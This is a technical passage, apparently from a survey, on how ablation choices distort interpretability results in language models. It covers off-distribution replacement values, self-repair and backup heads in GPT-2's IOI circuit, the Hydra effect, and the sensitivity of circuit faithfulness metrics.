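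The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only those hidden pathways that push neurons out of their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same test detected 80–94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed in range. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention.

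All of these experiments used patching and learned subspaces. Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation, so applying their results to it is an inference. Zero ablation could be more or less misleading than the methods they tested. It does not search for an effective direction, so it is less likely than DAS to exploit a hidden pathway. But zero is often further from natural activations than a patched value is. Ablation studies also usually look for the loss of an answer, which arbitrary disturbance can cause much more easily than it can produce a specific answer.

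### The same problem when researchers remove inputs

The problem is older than research on language model components. Statisticians often measure how much a model relies on an input feature by shuffling that feature's values among the examples and seeing how much the predictions worsen. This is the input-level counterpart of resample ablation. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

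In simulated data where the importance of each feature was known, random forests and neural networks ranked two features with a correlation of 0.9 above three others that mattered just as much, and frequently above one that mattered more. Linear models kept the correct order. All the models received the same kinds of impossible combinations of feature values, but a linear model applies the same rule everywhere, while a flexible model's output can be almost anything where it had no training data.

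Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed largely because it had never been trained on such images.

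Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a general remedy. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the features that seem important, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. This avoids unfamiliar inputs but, as they acknowledge, tests a different model. The new network can learn to use information that the original ignored, so its success does not show that the original could have done well without the deleted features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which variables matter for accuracy overall, not for any particular prediction. Retraining without a component shows whether a network can learn the task without it, while an ablation study tests what the component does in the existing network.

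Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the problem with replacing features lies in how a model responds to unfamiliar input. Because the model has learned nothing from data about such input, its response depends heavily on its random starting weights and other design choices, but people who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned. They also argue that, in a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the drop in confidence. If the altered input had been familiar, "we would be talking about a different model".

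One remedy is to train the model from the start on both complete texts and copies with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It has an advantage over ROAR because the model being explained is the same one that performs the task. But it requires changing how the model is trained, so it does not help researchers understand a model that someone else has already trained.

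Before this extra training, BERT models that judged whether sentences were positive or negative lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy when word embeddings were replaced with zeros than when the words were replaced with a special mask token. BERT's original training used that token to hide words, which probably explains the gap. After the extra training, the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

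### Whether resampling avoids the problem

Resample ablation uses only activations that the component produces, so it avoids both the centre of the ring and a zero that the component never outputs. It also tends to preserve the stream's normal scale. But it does nothing to make the new value consistent with the other activations. The proof by Grant and colleagues starts from two natural activations, and the pregnant man example combines two natural values. Li and Janson's IOI measurements fit this, since by their reasoning spoofing accounted for most of the damage from resampling the median component.

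Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict because the copied activation can conflict with the rest of the run only in the information that differs between the two prompts. Li and Janson consider this the main reason researchers use matched prompts so widely. Some conflict must remain, since the experimenter deliberately changes one component's information while other components keep theirs.

A stricter solution is to draw the replacement only from values that are plausible given everything else. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do this for input features, where ordinary shuffling can create impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired. They predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back to the predictions. If they first convert every feature to a normal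 distribution, the new points stay close to the real data. The resulting score measures only the information in a feature that the other features do not contain.

This restriction is more serious inside a network because, as Li and Janson note, the values of components often completely determine one another. In the example with singular and plural subjects, A always equals B, so the only plausible value for A given B is the one it already has. Conditional resampling would leave the run unchanged and give both components a score of zero, even if the model needs the information they share. The experimenter could instead copy both outputs from the same plural sentence. The two values would then agree, so the neuron that detects a mismatch would not activate, but the result would measure the effect of replacing the pair rather than A alone.

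## How other components offset an ablation

An ablation can do less damage than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later components read the changed residual stream and may compensate for the loss. A small effect therefore does not show that the component does nothing. A badly chosen replacement value can have the opposite effect, making the ablation do more damage than the loss of the component's information explains.

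### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is what its output contributes to the correct answer's logit. Component outputs add up in the residual stream, so an experimenter can calculate this effect by applying the unembedding to that component's output alone, using the normalisation scale from the normal run. The total effect of ablating the component also includes the resulting changes in later components.

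Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect on it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so later components made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

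Ablating a component can also do more harm than its direct effect suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads, for example, does far more harm because the name movers depend on them, even though the heads themselves write little towards the name "Mary". Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. One ablation can cause both repair and breakage, and the formula gives only their net effect.

### Backup heads in the IOI task

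Wang and colleagues discovered the effect while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three known name movers at once, using averages from their altered prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They looked for heads that directly affected the output after the knockout and called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers".

These eight heads behaved differently from one another before the knockout. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda add that backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation.

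*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the knockout with zeros on prompts from a single template and measured where the compensation came from. The table shows contributions to the logit difference. The fourth row is what remains after subtracting the attention heads' contributions from the total.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
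| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLP blocks and everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, but their total effect was 0.28, so self-repair offset 89% of the loss. The backup heads supplied only about half of this offset. The rest came from heads whose combined output had worked against the right answer, including the negative name movers.

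### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and followed the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect of resampling that layer's output from other prompts.

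They found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also break later layers. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18 in one example, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

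Late MLP blocks also compensated for the ablation. In the intact model, many of them lowered the leading token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They lowered it less after an ablation removed part of what raised it. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the extra contribution from attention and the weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer there with a direct effect of 1 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.3.

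Compensation also increased with the direct effect that the ablation removed. For attention layer 23, the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Early layers didn't show this relationship, because they have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still self-repairs, so dropout is not required for self-repair, although it may contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would have an effect similar to dropout, but they did not test this.

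### Single heads on ordinary text

Compensation for ablating a whole layer on factual prompts might be a special case. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Most heads matter on few tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was highest.

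Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

One part of it is normalisation. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP block reads their output. The cause is rescaling, since removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream. If the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 and everything grows by 2%, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5:

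$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$$

Ablating one head of Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with an average, and 100% when it was set to zero. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and treat the result as only a rough indication.

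Another part of the offset comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1, but ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. On over 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head, out of 11,008 in the layer, offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the largest of so many changes will always be fairly large, and many smaller changes cancelled each other out. The compensating neurons also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

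Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that models can compensate for an ablation because each layer improves a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads could then do the same job. The first would do it and leave a signal that it was done. If an experimenter ablated that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job. As evidence for this idea, they report that backup name movers start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. As evidence against it, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

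### Finding backups by ablating twice

Since ablating an inactive backup on its own changes nothing, Gong and colleagues proposed a different test in July 2026, called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter first chooses a set of primary heads $S$, and then measures how much the effect of ablating another head $u$ grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

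Here $z_M$ denotes the logits after ablating the heads in $M$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities the same.

Growth is zero for an irrelevant head, which has no effect in either state, and for a head that matters equally in both. A backup that does nothing until the primary heads fail has large growth, because its effect is zero in the first state and large in the second. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly inactive backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on those measurements can always distinguish them.

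The method was tested on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary heads and the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads. In this test, AUC (also called AUROC) is the probability that the method ranks a random backup above a random candidate that isn't a backup.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
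| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, because there were so many other candidates.

The identity of the primary heads mattered more than the size of the disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these sets as the primary heads, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Normalisation did not explain the result either. When they held the scale at its normal value, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth.

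This test is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups because they affected the output after a knockout, so a method that measures growth after a knockout should find them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any name movers. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five are known backups. The growth score ranked the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

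Someone still has to supply the primary heads. The evidence for the method is also weaker outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of heads, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that much apparent self-repair does not involve a component switching on. Their account uses the dose scale, on which $\lambda = +1$ is the component's normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is its activation on a matched input, and $\lambda = 0$ is the midpoint.

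They claim that a later unit $r$ responds along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is how much unit $r$ supports the right answer. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated component, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit follows that component's signal. A unit with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. The slope comes from the model's weights and normal operation, so it exists before any ablation. An ablation changes the dose of the component's signal, and $E_r$ changes linearly with that dose, at the slope $\gamma_r$.

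Suppose we pair each input on which the component outputs 4 with one on which it outputs 6, and a later counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$.

| Replacement | Dose if the normal value is 4 | Dose if the normal value is 6 | Counterweight's contribution on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Mean, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample of 4 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 or +0.5 |
| Sample of 6 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 or −0.5 |
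| Zero | +5 | −5 | −2.5 or +2.5 |

With mean ablation, the counterweight's contribution rises from −0.5 to 0. An experimenter would record this as a repair of 0.5, although the counterweight has only lost the signal it was opposing. At a dose of −1, the component's output favors the wrong answer, so opposing it favors the right one and the counterweight's contribution becomes positive.

On average, sampling gives the same result as the mean, but individual draws vary between −0.5 and +0.5. The account could therefore explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. Zero ablation puts the component far outside its normal operating range of −1 to 1. The last row extends the line to that point, but Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that it holds so far out. They tested no doses above +1, but they tested doses down to −7 and found that responses usually levelled off below −1.

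### Testing the straight line

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model classified statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the classification. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to different levels and measured how later units responded.

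They chose the later units from the weights alone, looking for neurons and directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" or "wrong". To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, they ran the partner statement with the core neurons at the matching dose, replaced the unit's activation with the one from that run, and recorded the change in the verdict.

Of 81 directions that could read the core neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One neuron in Gemma lowered the combined score for true and false statements by 2.1 in the normal run, but raised it by 1.1 when the core neurons received the opposite signal.

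Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured responses at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This supports a gradual response, but not specifically a straight line, because both new doses lie between points used for the fit. Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose gave better predictions than the straight lines, and so did fitting a curve, although the real curvature was small.

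Units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core neurons write tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. Alignment does not indicate whether the slope is positive or negative, and it predicted a unit's effect in the normal run about as well as it predicted the slope.

In a second test, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Of the ten known IOI heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. These were negative name mover 10.7, the third name mover and five heads classed as backups. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers varied the dose of 10.7 together with the name movers. The remaining two heads had slopes too close to zero to detect.

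Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of around 30%, because they checked three of the four large models and replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream. They say their limit does not apply to ablations that delete a component's output. In the co-ablation study, which used zero ablation, holding normalisation fixed removed about a fifth of the backups' growth, which suggests that normalisation plays a larger role there.

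The evidence covers one true-or-false task in four models and one small circuit in GPT-2. The search in the larger models selected only units with a readable connection to truth or falsity, so other units may have a different ratio of counterweights to relays.

### A backup that switches on, or an opposition that stops

The backup and counterweight explanations can predict the same result when an experimenter ablates one component. In both models below, component A writes 2 towards the right answer, and removing A lowers the output from 3 to 2.4. In the first model, component B is a backup that writes 1.4 only if A is missing. In the second, B is a counterweight that always writes −0.7 times A's output.

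| Intervention | Output with a backup | Output with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Zero A | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Zero B | 3 | 4.4 |
| Zero A and B | 1 | 2.4 |
| Zero A, hold B at its normal output | 1 | 1 |

Self-repair is 1.4 in both models. Holding B at its normal output shows that B's response to the ablation matters, but not which kind of response it is. Removing B alone, and then both components, distinguishes the two kinds.

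In GPT-2 small, some of the heads that compensate for the name movers are negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. They seem to contribute to self-repair by no longer opposing the answer. The known backups help the right answer both in the intact model and after the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues found that ablating one of these backups lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.047 in the intact model and 0.104 once the name movers were gone. A unit that helps in both states can still have a negative slope. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.1$ contributes 0.2 in the normal run and 0.3 at a dose of 0, so it is a counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' sense even though it never works against the answer.

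The change is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This is evidence against a backup that stays off until the name movers have failed. But both studies averaged over many prompts, and the average could still rise smoothly if a head switched on suddenly at a different point on each prompt. Testing for a switch would require measuring the response on individual prompts.

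Head 10.6 is a possible exception to the dose account. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues could not detect a slope when they varied two of them. The head may respond to the third name mover, to the unnatural zeros, or to a loss that the smaller intervention did not cause. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component with almost no slope switching on under ablation.

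A is unnecessary under both readings if later components can respond to its ablation, because most of the output survives without it. If B is a backup, A and B are necessary as a pair, and the small total effect understates what A contributes in a normal run. If B is a counterweight, the pair is not necessary, because zeroing both leaves the output at 2.4. The total effect of 0.6 then correctly measures what the model gains from A, and the direct effect of 2 overstates it, since B always cancels 1.4 of A's contribution.

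McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether to credit an effect to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after an ablation. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by stating which components were free to respond to the ablation. The same component can be unnecessary when later heads can respond but necessary when they are held at their normal outputs.

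Rushing and Nanda think partial self-repair is often tolerable when finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their effects shrink. Self-repair is a more serious problem for borderline components, and for narrow tasks such as IOI, where compensation can be almost complete.

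## Testing whole circuits by ablating everything else

When an experimenter ablates a few components, the rest of the model keeps running and may compensate. To find out whether a proposed circuit can produce a behaviour by itself, researchers reverse the experiment: they keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the output of model $M$ with only circuit $C$ intact as

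$$F(x) = M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a)), \qquad a \notin C$$

where $\tilde a$ is the replacement value for each activation $a$ outside the circuit. The components inside the circuit still compute their own activations, but from a residual stream in which everything else is a replacement value.

This is one of four ways to test a circuit with a clean and a corrupted input:

| Input | What the experimenter overwrites | What should happen if the circuit is right |
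|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour fails |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The behaviour still fails |

The second and third rows both test sufficiency, but the third is stricter. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run lets components outside the circuit receive clean information and pass it on. Overwriting everything outside the circuit prevents this, so information about the clean input can reach the output only through the circuit.

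### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging their IOI circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $C$ are intact, so $F(M)$ is the whole model's score. Let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the components in $K$.

$$\text{Faithfulness:} \quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{Completeness:} \quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

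$$\text{Minimality:} \quad \text{for every } v \in C, \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large}$$

Faithfulness supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Minimality supports the claim that each member of the circuit is necessary, but only within the circuit, and sometimes only after other members have been ablated. Completeness requires that ablating the same set of components $K$ affects the circuit and the full model equally. If $K$ is the whole circuit, this compares a fully ablated model with one that has lost only the circuit. A small difference means that the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour, so the circuit as a whole is necessary.

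Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and scores 1 if at least one route works and 0 otherwise.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Lowest minimality score of any member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both routes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both routes and an irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but only the second meets all the criteria.

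The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the IOI circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Each head in the circuit could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets one head at a time, they found completeness gaps of up to 3.09, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

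A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but knocking out random subsets and whole classes of components was enough to show that it was incomplete. Anyone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one.

The 87% also depends on components outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads are therefore nearly sufficient only in combination with the MLP blocks.

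Published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. For two of the circuits they examined, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Components, connections and positions

Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of connections but test it by ablating components. For example, a circuit may contain heads A, B and C and include the connection from A to B but not the one from A to C. Ablating the components outside the circuit leaves the connection from A to C in place. To test the circuit as described, the experimenter has to patch that connection and leave the one from A to B intact.

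Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Their test therefore kept connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers.

A circuit may also specify where in the text each component acts. The duplicate token heads act at the second "John", so a strict test keeps their outputs there and replaces them at every other position, while a looser test keeps them everywhere.

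### How the scores of published circuits changed

In 2024, Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They kept the IOI circuit the same and changed the test one step at a time. They scored the circuit by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
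| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at all positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favor of the right name is larger in the circuit than in the full model, which is no better than matching it. Ablating connections removes more than ablating heads does, so the extra connections it removes must, on balance, lower the logit difference in the intact model. An account of how the model does the task should include them.

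The last row of the table involves the same problem as averaging recovery scores, because prompts on which the intact model's logit difference is small can dominate the result. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores of tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

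They found similar sensitivity in a circuit that completes Python function documentation in a small attention-only model. When they ablated connections, the circuit scored much better with average values than with resampled ones. Unlike in the IOI task, limiting the circuit to its specified positions lowered the score, which suggests that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

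The most extreme case was a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% under resampling and roughly 33%, the same as guessing, when Miller and colleagues replaced everything else with averages. Resampling gave a score below chance because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they promoted a wrong answer.

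This result weakens the original study less than the score suggests, because the study was meant to find where the model recalls the fact, not everything needed to produce the answer. The more relevant test for that purpose is ablating the circuit itself, which destroyed the behaviour with both replacements.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts also depends on the ablation and the measure, because these help determine what the circuit has to do. If everything else is set to zero, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name next. If everything else is replaced with its average over similar prompts, those averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

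They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information unchanged, but essential under zeroing, which destroys it.

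Conmy and colleagues had earlier graded three search methods that relied on resampling, treating the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer. The methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling as the correct answer and had all three methods work on connections. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

One reply is that a clearly stated question determines which ablation is right. Zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. To measure what a component contributes compared with its usual output on some kind of text, the experimenter should resample its output from that text, or use the average output as an approximation that takes less compute.

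The reply and the conclusion are compatible, since both treat the choice of ablation as part of the claim. But even a clear question leaves some choices open. Mean ablation, for example, is undefined without a reference set to average over, and an average over general web text may remove nearly as much of what a task needs as zero ablation does.

### Why zero ablation usually needs a larger circuit

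Zero ablation removes constants that a task relies on, so a circuit has to include the components that supply them. It also pushes later components further off-distribution, which makes unimportant components look important. García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small by working backwards from the last layer, deleting a component if its removal raised the KL divergence from the original model by less than a threshold. Because of these two effects, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation did at the same threshold.

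On a task that requires the third letter of an acronym, zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving just two attention heads and all the MLP blocks intact.

But the smaller circuit leaves out more of the mechanism. Mean ablation excludes even an essential component if it does the same thing on every prompt of the task, because replacing its output with the average preserves its effect. If all the prompts are Python code, for example, the circuit does not need a component that identifies the language as Python. In the IOI task, García-Carrasco and colleagues removed 72% of the parameters and kept 96.5% accuracy, although the remaining model contained only 36% of the heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. They suggest that averages can replace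 some of the missing heads, and that others contribute very little.

The rule has exceptions. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) usually obtained much smaller circuits by ablating with zeros than with averages. The averages came from the model's general training text rather than the task's prompts, so they would not have supplied the task-specific constants, which may explain part of the difference.

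### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

A circuit can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency and still reveal little about a particular task. In May 2026, Li and Subramani asked whether the same components matter from one example to the next (consistency), and whether a task depends more on its own circuit than on the circuits of other tasks (specificity). They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions.

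For each example, they took the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect, using either of two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its examples. They then ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, so these are tests of necessity. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ from ablating the circuit of task $B$, the specificity gap is

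$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

In the table, necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and makeup, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Units and scoring method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
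|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, since a task's circuit covered a median of 78–89% of what mattered on a single example. But they were not very specific, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific but covered only about 4–5% of what mattered on a single example.

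The main reason for the low specificity is that the larger circuits share components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani point out that this overlap may reflect how the models work, with many tasks reusing general-purpose parts, rather than a failure of the method. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating only the components that its circuit did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

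The circuits also depended more on the scoring method than on the task. On a scale where 0 means no components in common and 1 means identical circuits, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

### Small circuits that work for the wrong reason

An automatic search tries many combinations of components to ablate, and one of them may give the right output by accident. Suppose four components add +3, +2, −2 and −3 to the logit of some answer. These cancel, so the full model has no tendency to give that answer. A search that keeps the first two components and ablates the others gets a logit of +5 and appears to have found a circuit. The number of possible subsets doubles with every extra component, so there are many more such accidents in a large model.

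Drori found this problem in a method that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections, and then prune everything a task does not need. Drori repeated this with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the normal task, the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

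Pruning found a circuit of only about 30 nodes (single entries of the model's internal vectors) that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The normal task needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a method that describes what a model does should not find a small circuit for something the model does not do.

The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one, an attention head put most of its attention on the name in the original model but spread it evenly after pruning. In another, a node responded to male names in the original model but to female names in the pruned one. All of these circuits did well on the measure that the search optimised.

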